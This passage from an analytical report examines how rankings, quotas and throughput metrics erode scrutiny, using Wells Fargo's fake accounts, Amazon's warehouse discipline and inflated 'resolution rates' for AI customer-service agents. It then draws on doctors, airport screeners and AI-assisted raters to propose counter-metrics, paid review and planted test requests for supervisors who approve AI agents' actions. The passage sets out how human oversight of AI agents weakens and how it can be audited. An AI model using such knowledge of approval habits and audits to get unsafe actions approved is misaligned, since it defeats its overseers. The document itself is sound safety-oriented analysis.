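The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), for which the board's independent directors drew on 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents. The directors had an interest in blaming management, and Bloxham criticised them in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (2017) for largely ignoring the board's own role. But much of their evidence consists of managers' emails and the bank's own data.

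The bank's retail division gave its branches targets for the number of accounts, credit cards and other products they sold. Executives called their plans "50/50" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Reports called Motivators ranked managers' areas by sales, down to the district level, and some managers "lived and died by" them. A scorecard, updated daily, showed employees their progress against the plan. Bankers could also earn bonuses, which in early 2012 were $250 a quarter for about nine qualifying sales a day and $800 for 13.

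The division set each year's targets by adding growth to the previous year's sales, which included accounts that nobody wanted. Suppose a district sells 1,000 accounts, 200 of them useless to the customer, and must sell 10% more each year. If real demand stays at 800, the district needs 300 useless accounts the next year, a 50% increase, and 410 the year after.

The bank did measure quality, using the share of new accounts where customers deposited more than a trivial sum. This funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Over a similar period, allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in one quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013.

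### What managers came to accept

Senior managers knew that many of the accounts were worthless. They called these accounts "slippage" and regarded some of it as a normal part of retail business. According to many witnesses, the division's head of planning thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. A member of the planning team warned that strict enforcement would make staff too cautious, and that they would pass up good sales as well as bad ones.

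The bank's guideline set a minimum funding rate of 87.5%, so one new account in eight could be empty without breaching it. The regional leader in Arizona told a district manager to stay above the minimum but to remember the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Arizona went from last to first in the regional sales ranking within two years, through some good management as well as intense pressure, and the head of the division held up its leader as a model.

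In the approval model, this is a raised threshold. The managers could see signs of a problem and allowed it because they valued the sales more. Their reasoning made some sense if an empty account did no harm. Consultants working for the directors' lawyers found that only 1.7% of the unfunded accounts had incurred fees that the bank did not reverse. But managers gave too little weight to the possibility that some customers had never agreed to the accounts, and to the misuse of customers' personal information. By November 2019 the bank had refunded at least $42.9 million to customers.

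Managers also underestimated how much misconduct there was. In late 2013 they learned that the division was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year for sales violations. The chief executive, John Stumpf, took this as good news because he thought it meant the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. Wells Fargo's directors point out that the figure covered only the people the bank had caught, and that dismissals of 1% a year add up over time.

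The bank made little effort to catch offenders, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. In 2020, the OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* accused five former executives of letting the problem continue. It alleges that monitoring began only around 2012 and flagged just the worst 0.01% or 0.05% of offenders. One check looked for employees who moved a customer's money into a new account and straight back out to make the account look funded. It flagged employees to investigators after they did this with at least 50 accounts in five months, or with more than 10% of the accounts they opened in four months.

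The bank's head of investigations testified that an employee's boss was almost certain to know about a missed target, while the chance of getting caught for an unauthorised sale was very small. The bank dismissed about 8,520 people over their sales performance from 2011 until the autumn of 2016, and about 5,300 for sales violations over a slightly shorter period. Branch managers, like a call-centre team leader who sees handling times daily but rarely hears a bad call, had far better information about sales volume than about harm to customers.

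Measures of quality did not solve this, because the staff being judged learned to falsify that data too. The bank's consultants identified about 1.5 million accounts that employees might have funded with customers' money without permission. Some employees said they did this because an account had to be funded to count as a sale. Others entered false phone numbers so that unhappy customers would not receive a satisfaction survey, which at one branch led to the deletion of at least 192 numbers.

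The suspect accounts barely affected the bank's preferred measure, the number of products per household. It was 6.16 at the end of 2013, and removing every suspect account and card opened between May 2011 and July 2015 would have lowered it by no more than 0.04 in any quarter. The OCC nonetheless argues that unauthorised sales inflated the measure and supported the share price. Either way, an executive watching only this number would have been unlikely to notice the misconduct.

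The bank's auditors repeatedly rated its controls "Effective". They were reassured that the bank investigated violations and dismissed the people responsible. They also judged the bonus plans to be balanced from the plan documents, without asking bankers how the plans affected them.

### What happened to people who objected

The bank's own investigators expected 680 cases of sales manipulation in 2004, up from 63 in 2000, and concluded that employees cheated because they feared losing their jobs. They recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping sales goals and stop threatening people with dismissal for missing them. They also described two other banks that had changed their incentive schemes and then dismissed far fewer people. Their report reached the chief auditor and several other senior staff, but the directors found no evidence that it went any higher.

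When regional managers later complained that the targets were too high, senior executives thought the managers were bargaining for easier goals or covering up bad management. In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast region, raised her concerns with the bank's chief risk officer. The head of the division told her to stop talking to the risk officer and to "toe the line".

In *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate SoCal whistleblower*, the U.S. Department of Labor describes a branch manager in Pomona, California, who reported that bankers working under her were opening accounts without customers' knowledge. The bank dismissed her in September 2011. The department found that the bank fired her because of her reports, and ordered it to reinstate her and pay $577,500.

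The directors' lawyers had found no pattern of retaliation by April 2017, but their review was limited and unfinished. They had examined ten case files and asked 11 former employees for interviews, and three agreed. The $5.4 million order that MPR News covered concerned a manager in the wealth-management business and was unrelated to the fake accounts.

Executives eventually faced penalties too. The board dismissed five for cause and took back or withheld more than $180 million from senior leaders. In January 2025 the OCC fined three executives $10 million, $7 million and $1.5 million (MLex, *US OCC fines three ex-Wells Fargo execs $18.5 million*, 2025). The OCC reports that eight others it had charged had already agreed to pay a total of $43,175,000. These penalties came years after the sales, so they could have influenced managers' decisions at the time only if the managers had expected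 them.

### Rankings, quotas, pay and fear of dismissal

Nobody can say exactly how much rankings, quotas, bonuses and the threat of dismissal each contributed to the misconduct, because the bank used them together. Employees' explanations suggest that bonuses mattered less than the other three. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of people who left after investigations. Most had admitted misconduct, and they often blamed pressure to sell but seldom mentioned bonuses. However, employees may have preferred not to admit to greed, and the records do not represent all offenders because the lawyers deliberately chose a high proportion of managers.

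The quotas probably mattered more than the rankings to branch staff. The bank abolished its main ranking, the Motivator reports, in 2014 after regional leaders complained of a "culture of shaming", but it kept its sales targets until October 2016. It dismissed 1,327 people for sales violations in 2014, 960 in 2015 and 483 in the first five months of 2016, so the misconduct continued after the ranking ended. It may have become less common, but the bank was also lowering its targets and checking more, so the fall in dismissals does not show how much effect the ranking had.

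There is better reason to think that rank affected managers. The Motivator compared their districts and regions, and they used it to pressure the people below them. Shelley Freeman, who ran the Los Angeles region, told her team in 2007 that they were 15th and that she hated percentages starting with a 9. In 2012 she wrote that rankings encouraged more bad behaviour than good, and apologised for emphasising being first so much. This is one manager's judgment, but she had used the rankings herself and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage.

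A quota can also turn into something like a ranking when managers keep raising it, because meeting the target no longer ends the pressure. In 2009 a bank investigator reported that a manager was preparing to dismiss a banker who had reached 105% of the goal, apparently because a regional president expected everyone to reach 120%.

### When a silent customer counts as a success

Companies often judge AI customer-service agents by their resolution rate, the share of conversations in which the agent supposedly solved the problem. Another common measure is the containment rate, the share that the agent handled without passing the customer to a person. Companies can calculate both rates without checking whether the customer got what they needed.

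Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin, counts a resolution when a customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. It calls the second kind an "assumed resolution". SparrowDesk also counts customers who leave and don't reply for 24 hours, and bills for them. Mava's *Auto-Resolve Tickets* describes an even looser rule. If someone clicks a button in the chatbot but never writes a message, Mava assumes after an hour or two that they no longer need help and marks the ticket resolved.

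Zendesk is stricter. It waits for 72 hours of inactivity and has an AI system check that the agent's response was relevant. A relevant answer can still be wrong, but Zendesk's marketing promises that the AI check confirms the problem "was actually solved". Zendesk also says it never charges for abandoned chats.

The invented figures below show what can happen when a company makes it harder to reach a person. In this example, human staff solve every problem that reaches them.

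| Outcome of 1,000 conversations | Person easy to reach | Person hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Customer confirms that the answer helped | 300 | 300 |
| Customer leaves silently with the problem solved | 350 | 350 |
| Customer leaves silently with the problem unsolved | 150 | 250 |
| Customer asks for a person | 200 | 100 |
| Reported resolution rate | 80% | 90% |
| Customers who got help from the agent or a person | 85% | 75% |

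The agent is no better in the second column, but its reported rate is ten points higher and the share of customers who get help is ten points lower. It would overtake a competitor with an accurate rate of 85% on a leaderboard. A manager who sees the 90% rate might also trust the agent with riskier requests, such as cancellations or larger refunds, though none of these vendors reports on its pages whether managers do this.

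Users have noticed similar problems. One Zendesk customer, commenting on the company's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, tested the feature on about 100 real tickets and found that about 30% had not really been resolved automatically. For example, if a human worker was slow to reply over a weekend, the 72 hours could run out and the ticket would count as the AI agent's success. With so few tickets, chance alone could move the figure by about nine points either way, and other companies may have quite different results.

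Customers who return through a different channel are harder to count. In an August 2026 Intercom forum post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a user explains that Intercom cancels a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but not if the customer sends an email three days later. A reply from the company's own staff does not necessarily cancel a resolution either. Intercom had told its own customers at an event that it would, then corrected itself in the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*.

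Vendors provide some of the information needed to spot these errors. Intercom shows managers assumed and confirmed resolutions separately, along with a customer experience score, and Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* introduces separate counts for "contained" and "verified" resolutions. Charging per resolution also gives the buyer a financial reason to dispute false ones. But the person who pays the bill may not be the one judged on the resolution rate, who has a reason to leave false resolutions in the count.

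Even a confirmed resolution shows only that the customer was satisfied. In the refund shop, a customer who received money they had no right to would still confirm that the agent had helped. Staff would have to check refund decisions against the shop's rules to find wrongful refunds, and contact a random sample of the customers who went silent to find abandoned ones. Both checks take staff time, and neither would raise the agent's resolution rate.

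## Warehouses where software sets the pace

A call-centre team leader sees each worker's speed on a screen and decides whether to act on it. In some warehouses, software also identifies slow workers and starts the disciplinary process, and the supervisor decides whether to stop it. Someone supervising an AI agent is in a similar position if the agent will act unless they object. The evidence here concerns human workers and their managers, and most of it comes from one company, Amazon.

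Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work, measure it or discipline workers. The definition in the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) covers any software that does part of a manager's job, whether or not it uses AI.

### What managers told the OECD

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. About 90% of American firms had tools for evaluating workers, a category that includes performance leaderboards, but only 35% of European firms and 11% of Japanese firms did.

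Among managers who used the tools, 60% thought their own decisions had improved. They said they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. But nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common, raised by 28%, was that nobody was clearly responsible when a decision was wrong. Almost as many, 27%, said they could not follow the software's logic, and the same share said the software did not protect workers' health well enough.

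The managers were judging their own decisions, and people can be confident in poor decisions. The tools also included harmless ones, such as scheduling software. The finding about responsibility is more useful here because, in the approval model, a supervisor who can blame the software expects to bear a smaller share, s, of any loss and so tolerates more risk.

### From a scan to a warning

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report on Amazon by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, is the most detailed public account of a disciplinary system. The staff conducted 135 interviews with workers, who volunteered and may not be typical, and obtained 285 documents from the company. The report describes practices up to 2024.

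Amazon's software records the time each time a worker scans an item, then calculates the worker's rate in items per hour and the seconds between items. At one warehouse, the expected rate for packing small boxes was 250 an hour, or one every 14.4 seconds. At some sites, workers can also see how they rank. A manager messaged one packer that she was eighth out of 63 that morning.

Each week the software compares workers with others doing the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. New workers are exempt until they have worked 160 hours. In 2020 the system flagged people only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less, but the committee could not establish whether this condition still applied. Under that condition, the system would not flag a packer doing 130 boxes an hour against a target of 250. If the condition no longer applies, the system would flag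 20 people every week at a site with 400 workers in the same job, even if all 400 had doubled their speed.

A written warning can lead to a final warning and then dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that it dismisses very few people this way.

The manager's role is clearest in the rules on idle time, when a worker is not scanning or has logged off. In December 2023 the software recorded 48 idle minutes for a worker in DuPont, Washington. The manager had to ask why, and the worker said he had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and issued a written warning for the remaining 34. A worker at another site said the limit was 30 minutes a shift. If the same limit applied in DuPont, the worker would have avoided the warning had the manager excused another four minutes.

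This manager had discretion and used some of it. The committee describes warnings for slow work as automatic, so managers may have less control over those.

### What it costs a manager to excuse a worker

Amazon's managers also have targets. A spreadsheet that a worker gave the Senate HELP Committee compares a site's daily output with goals from head office, and managers must explain any shortfall to site and regional leaders. At several sites, junior managers must audit their slowest workers on every shift. One audit form includes a check of whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen.

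A junior manager said her superiors would blame poor results on audits she had not done. She disliked pushing people to work harder and asked, "What if that person's having a bad day?" If she lets such a person work slowly, she may have to defend both the missed audit and the lower output. Issuing a warning instead could shift the risk to the worker, who may rush and get hurt.

A supervisor of AI agents who refuses a request may similarly have to explain a slower queue, while a customer bears the harm from a bad approval. But Amazon's managers were deciding how hard to push a person they could see and talk to, which could make them more lenient than someone approving requests from software.

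### Amazon's studies of pace and injury

In March 2020 Amazon stopped disciplining people for working slowly and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. After its injury rate fell to 40% below the 2019 level early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the company began to study the causes of injuries. An internal team called Project Soteria analysed data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the team concluded that the pause in discipline had contributed to the lower injury rate.

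Soteria also found that at some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. The team thought stress and fear of dismissal were responsible, which is plausible. Another possible explanation is that some workers were already in pain, slowed down, received a warning and only then reported the injury.

The Soteria team proposed continuing the pause while it studied the question. Amazon's leaders refused and asked for ways to reduce injuries without lowering productivity. The team then suggested flagging the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%. Amazon used the 3% figure when it resumed discipline in October 2020, but later went back to 5%.

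In 2022 Soteria proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robot brought goods to a worker. Amazon asked a second internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis behind the proposal. Core AI found that faster workers got hurt less. Those who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers might simply be more prone to injury, and advised against testing the gap. Amazon followed that advice.

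Core AI acknowledges two weaknesses in this result. Some workers may have been slow because they were already injured, and the team could not follow individuals over time to find out. It also had data on how fast people worked, but not on how fast Amazon expected them to work. A skilled worker might handle 250 items an hour safely, while a less skilled one might get hurt trying to reach 200. The study therefore did not test whether pressure to speed up causes injuries, which is what matters for rankings.

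Another project, Elderwand, studied back injuries among pickers, who take items from shelves carried by robots. It recommended a limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, compared with an average of 2,398, and estimated that this would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. Picks would also fall by 19.1%, so the team seems to have assumed that injuries fall in proportion to picks. But Elderwand also estimated that each additional 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies that the limit would reduce the risk by only about 3% or 4%. The limit might still have been worthwhile, but its benefit is much less certain than the larger figure suggests.

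In a three-month trial at one Amazon warehouse in Washington, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job. Muscle and joint injuries fell by half. The average picking rate dropped at first from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made the programme permanent, though the company has said publicly that it uses some job rotation.

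### Amazon's reply and events since

Amazon called the Senate report selective and outdated. It said its rate of recordable injuries, those needing more than first aid, fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while its deliveries got faster. The company attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, not to pushing staff harder. If so, the fall in injuries provides little evidence about what happens when a picker has to move faster.

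The two sides also use different comparisons. The Senate staff calculated that the injury rate at Amazon's warehouses was over 30% higher than the warehouse industry's average in 2023. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with others that have more than 1,000 employees. Amazon's injury rate could be falling, and close to that of other very large warehouses, but still be above the industry average.

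Amazon says its economists found Soteria's methods unsound and that it never used the project's paper. It also says Elderwand's forced breaks did not work in a trial. But in testimony that Amazon's lawyers cited to the committee, a witness explained that the software could not enforce the limit on picks. The trial was also too small to measure injuries. It therefore leaves open whether a working limit would protect workers' backs.

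Amazon's strongest evidence comes from a court case. Washington State had cited the company for endangering workers, partly through the pace of work. In 2024, after six weeks of testimony, a judge cancelled the citations and ruled that the state had not shown the pace to be hazardous. Amazon won again on appeal, and the state said it planned a further challenge. Unlike the Senate staff, the judge heard testimony about Soteria from witnesses whom both sides could question, but the ruling does not prove that the pace was safe.

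In October 2026 a coalition of labour and community groups asked New York State to investigate Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). The state opened an investigation of a Staten Island warehouse in early November. Open Society Foundations, which supports the union's campaign, reports in *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* that workers there say two recent state laws have changed little. The investigation may not confirm what they say.

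### California's limits on quotas

The California Legislature's *Warehouse distribution centers* (2021), usually called AB 701, regulates employers' productivity measures as well as working conditions. Most safety laws regulate only the conditions and let employers choose their own measures. AB 701 took effect in January 2022 and covers employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across several in the state.

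California law requires employers to give each worker a written description of every quota they must meet and any punishment for missing it, according to the law firm Proskauer. The law bars quotas that prevent people from taking meal or rest breaks or following safety rules. Perkins Coie, another law firm, says it also bars quotas that leave no time to use the toilet, including reasonable time to walk there. Employers may not punish anyone for missing a barred quota. The worker in DuPont would have had a stronger case in California, although the law covers quotas and his warning was for idle time.

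A worker who suspects that a quota breaks these rules can request 90 days of their own speed data, which the employer must supply within 21 days (Fisher Phillips). If the employer disciplines the worker within 90 days of the request, the law presumes retaliation (JD Supra).

In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5,901,700 for failing to give workers at two warehouses written quotas. 404 Media reports that the state counted 59,017 violations at $100 each. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that the violations affected nearly 3,000 workers over about six months, so the fine was roughly $2,000 per worker.

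Amazon argued that it had no quotas to disclose because it compared workers with their peers. The commissioner rejected this argument, saying that a pace workers must keep to avoid discipline is a quota. Amazon appealed, and repeated in a statement to the Los Angeles Times (2024) that it has no "fixed quotas" and judges individuals over a long period against the whole site's performance.

A standard based on peer comparison is hard to disclose in a useful way. Suppose a warehouse flags the slowest 5% of its packers each week, and that group does fewer than 180 boxes an hour one week and fewer than 190 the next. A packer who does 185 both weeks is flagged only in the second. The employer can explain the rule in advance, but nobody knows the cutoff until the week is over. A leaderboard of people who run AI agents creates the same uncertainty, and they can protect themselves only by working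 faster than they expect their colleagues to.

California had issued $7.8 million in penalties under the law by June 2024, about three-quarters of that to Amazon, which shows that the state enforces the duty to disclose. No one knows whether warehouses have slowed down or become safer. Researchers could compare injuries in California with those in other states before and after 2022, but New York, Oregon and Washington have since passed similar laws, which leaves fewer states for comparison.

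A company could adopt a rule like California's ban on unsafe quotas for the people who supervise its AI agents. In the invented refund shop, Agent B handled 60 tickets an hour when its supervisor spent a minute reviewing each one. If the shop's policy required that minute, the supervisor could not meet a target of 72 tickets an hour without breaking the policy, so the rule would forbid that target.

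### When caution needs a justification

Amazon's system suggests that software can make leniency an exception that managers have to justify, because a warning is the default.

Under the approval model, such a default could matter even without a ranking. The model assumed that refusing a request involves no effort or awkwardness for the supervisor. If refusing requires a written justification, and e measures the effort and awkwardness of giving one, the approval threshold becomes (b + r + e) / (sL). With the earlier figures and no ranking, an e of 15 raises the threshold from 1% to 2.5%. The supervisor then approves the 80 requests with a 2% risk of harm, just as the ranked supervisor did. If approvals needed the justification instead, an e of 5 would lower the threshold to 0.5%.

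The case in DuPont fits this account, since the manager excused only the minutes for which there was a specific reason. But the case comes from a list of disciplinary actions, which would leave out any worker whose manager excused them completely, and there could be many such workers.

Other evidence suggests that managers' own attitudes matter too. An internal Amazon team noticed that while the company paused discipline for speed and quality, managers gave more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety. Removing the software's flags evidently did not make them lenient in general, although the pandemic may also have given them new rules to enforce. In the OECD survey, managers said that their tools had increased their autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that software usually makes decisions for them. New York's police sergeants approved at least 90% of unlawful stops without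 any software recommending approval.

Amazon could answer part of the question by publishing how many flags its managers excuse, and whether managers at sites behind on their targets excuse fewer.

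## Measures and incentives that keep scrutiny up

An organisation that compares its supervisors can count harm as well as speed, pay for accurate review, plant test cases in the queue, or give the approvals to someone who gets no credit for the output. The evidence for these remedies comes from doctors, airport screeners and paid volunteers. Some of the volunteers worked with AI systems, but those systems could only give advice, not take actions.

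### Showing harm beside output

A counter-metric is a measure of harm, error or rule-breaking that a dashboard shows beside a throughput metric. In the invented refund shop, the dashboard could list each supervisor's wrongful refunds next to the tickets closed per hour. Other organisations could count false approvals, actions later reversed, or incidents that caused damage.

Reversals are easy to count where software records them, but they reflect only the mistakes that someone noticed. To find false approvals, an independent reviewer has to recheck a random sample. If 2% of a supervisor's approvals are false, a sample of 50 contains one on average and has a 36% chance of containing none, so the reviewer does a lot of work and learns little about any one supervisor.

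Incidents matter most, but they are usually too rare for a monthly ranking. Suppose ten equally careful supervisors each average one incident a month. In a typical month, about four will have no incidents, and there is a 57% chance that at least one will have three or more. Managers who ranked them by these counts would be praising and blaming people for luck.

Real differences between supervisors are also hard to see in a single month's counts. If one supervisor averages two incidents a month and another averages one, the first will have the higher count in only 61% of months and the lower count in 18%. Over a full year, the first will have the higher count about 97% of the time. A yearly figure is much fairer, but it comes too late to show that someone stopped reading requests last week.

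In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for the software delivery research programme DORA, Conaway (2026) recommends that software teams pair the usual delivery measures with the cost per accepted change and the rate at which code needs rework. A rework rate is more useful than an incident count for frequent comparisons because rework is common. But a team can lower its rework rate by leaving poor code alone, and Conaway does not report testing whether showing these figures makes reviewers more careful.

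A counter-metric also has to matter to the people it describes. In the approval model, a supervisor went back to refusing the 2% requests only when a harm lowered their rank by more than 25 finished tasks raised it. A column of incident counts that nobody discusses probably carries a much smaller penalty. If managers do discuss the column, it can come to measure whatever is easiest to count, as happened with cameras and forms in ComplianceStat.

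### Comparing doctors on unnecessary prescriptions

An organisation can also rank people on the harmful act itself. Meeker and colleagues tested this in a 2016 trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The clinicians often prescribed antibiotics for flu, bronchitis and similar infections that did not call for them. A doctor who does this resembles a supervisor who gives a false approval, since both jobs sometimes require saying no.

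In the 18-month trial, researchers randomly assigned clinicians to one or more of three measures, or to none. One measure was peer comparison, a monthly email that compared a clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the clinicians who prescribed inappropriately least often. Another prompted clinicians to write a justification whenever they prescribed an antibiotic, and the third suggested other treatments on screen. Everyone, including the control group, received education about the guidelines.

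Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group. The drop was significantly larger than in the control group under peer comparison and written justification, but not under suggested alternatives. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes how the researchers followed the clinicians for a year after the measures ended.

| Measure | Inappropriate prescribing at the start of the follow-up year | At the end |
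|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Only the peer-comparison group was still doing significantly better than the control group after a year. The researchers suggest that careful prescribing may have become part of how these doctors saw themselves. Requiring written justification worked while the requirement lasted, which supports the approval model's prediction that people do less of whatever they have to explain. Under this requirement, people have to justify the risky choice, whereas Amazon's warehouse managers had to justify leniency.

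The effect of peer comparison can fade after the feedback stops. In another programme, *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* reports that antibiotic prescribing fell from 35.2% to 23.0% of visits while 29 practices received education and peer feedback. It then rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, reversing about half of the improvement. The study compared time periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes could have contributed.

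A manager who only compares figures from before and after a dashboard is introduced could also give it too much credit. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a pilot of the same three measures in which the antibiotic prescribing rate for infections that did not need antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the drop was not significantly linked to any of the measures. All the clinicians had completed an educational module and knew they were in a study, and either could have made them more careful.

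The method works only if software can recognise the harmful act. Medical records contain both the diagnosis and the prescription, so software can count inappropriate prescriptions without anyone rechecking them (though a doctor could improve the figure by recording a different diagnosis). An organisation could likewise count an AI agent's breaches of a clear rule, such as sending data to an unapproved recipient. It could not count harmful requests that look harmless this way, like the file of invoice rows that Hossain and colleagues describe. Meeker and colleagues also did not test their comparison against a ranking by speed, so the trial does not show which would influence a supervisor more if both were shown.

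### Paying for accurate review

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The analysis focuses on 280 sentences for which a separate AI fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict and was right about 60% of the time. Some workers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right.

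| Accuracy of workers who saw no AI advice | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| All 280 sentences | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Sentences the AI fact-checker got wrong | 61.4% | 67.1% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance. The gain on the sentences that the AI got wrong was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), which is weak evidence in a study with so many comparisons. Jain and colleagues think the bonus improved these workers' performance on harder sentences. It did not help them resist bad advice, since they had not seen the AI's verdict.

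Other workers saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, and they still deferred to it when paid for accuracy. On sentences the AI got wrong, they were significantly less accurate than workers who had the same bonus but saw no advice.

Changing the screen worked better than paying workers a bonus. When Jain and colleagues showed workers the AI's search results and quotations but hid its verdict, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences the AI had got right and did not fall on those it had got wrong. An approval screen could show which files an agent will change and which rule applies, but leave out the agent's assurance that the action is safe. The benefit may be temporary, because the display no longer helped in a later round with more practised workers. By then, workers without AI help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, so practice may do more for accuracy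 than a bonus does.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, looked at the cost of effort. In their model, a person who wants to maximise their own payoff accepts an AI's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

A person can knowingly accept answers from an AI that is less accurate than they are, because checking isn't worth the trouble. Suppose the person's chance of being right, P(H), is 85%, the cost of working the problem out, λ, is 2, and the reward for a correct answer, γ, and the penalty for a wrong one, β, add up to 20. The person will then accept answers from an AI whose chance of being right, P(AI), is only 75%. A bonus of λ / P(H) for each correct independent answer, or about 2.35 here, removes the bias.

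Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 blurred images. Each image came with an AI's suggestion and confidence level, and participants could accept the suggestion or work out the answer themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. Another earned 3p for every correct answer, plus 3p if they had worked it out themselves. The last group earned 3p for every correct answer, plus 6p if they had worked it out themselves and the AI was unsure.

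| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer where the AI was better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted the AI's answer where people were better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people less willing to accept the AI's answer, even when they should have accepted it. Some of them also only appeared to work independently. With a bonus on every image, participants chose to solve an image themselves but then gave the AI's answer in 45% of cases, compared with 17% without a bonus. A supervisor paid for each "full review" could similarly open the file, wait a moment and approve it without checking the work.

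The paper reports the differences in overall accuracy as statistically significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally too small to distinguish from chance with 60 people in each group. The changes in how often people accepted the AI's answer are much larger and more convincing.

If the accuracy figures are right, people offered the targeted bonus worked more slowly and so gave about one fewer correct answer each than people offered no bonus, but they also gave about one fewer wrong answer. That would be a bad trade when people are judging blurred photographs, but a good one when they are deciding whether to delete a database. A dashboard that counted only correct answers would make the more accurate group look worse.

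The researchers could offer these bonuses because they knew the right answers. An organisation usually doesn't know which of its supervisors' approvals were right unless it wrote some of the requests itself.

### Planting known bad cases

Airport security has long tested screeners with cases whose answers are known. Software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. This gives screeners frequent feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are so rare. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

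Seeded audits address a weakness in human attention, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which reducing the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Supervisors of a reliable AI agent face the same problem, since nearly everything they see is safe.

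Planting bad requests makes them more common, but that alone may not stop supervisors from missing them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including making people slow down or search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped, and they also led to more false alarms. An organisation that plants bad requests should therefore also track how many legitimate ones its supervisors refuse. In breast screening, inserting test cases did not improve detection more than having two people read each image, so a second reviewer may be a better use of money for the most dangerous actions.

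The tests must also look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from a European airport. Screeners at the airport had caught 88% of these images. The raters judged 34% of them to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These faults appeared in 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. A screener who learns to recognise the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

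For AI agents, an organisation could base planted requests on its own past incidents, with names and details changed. It would also need software that stops a planted action from running if a supervisor approves it. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command shows the method is practical.

A seeded audit needs more cases than managers might expect. Suppose a company wants to find out whether supervisors who see a ranking approve 15% of planted bad requests while those who don't see one approve 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of cases in each group is roughly

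(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

A slightly more exact formula gives about 140 cases. If one request in 100 is planted, a supervisor who handles 720 requests a day needs about four working weeks to see that many, while one who handles 120 a day needs nearly six months. Spreading the cases over many supervisors is quicker but requires more cases, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. With ten cases per person and a correlation of 0.1 between the same person's decisions, each group needs about 270 cases.

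Small audits can also make a supervisor look safer than they are. A supervisor who approves 5% of bad requests has about a 5% chance of catching all 60 planted in an audit, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a false-approval rate near 5%. Managers can use such results to compare groups or to spot people who miss a great many cases, but not to rank individuals every month.

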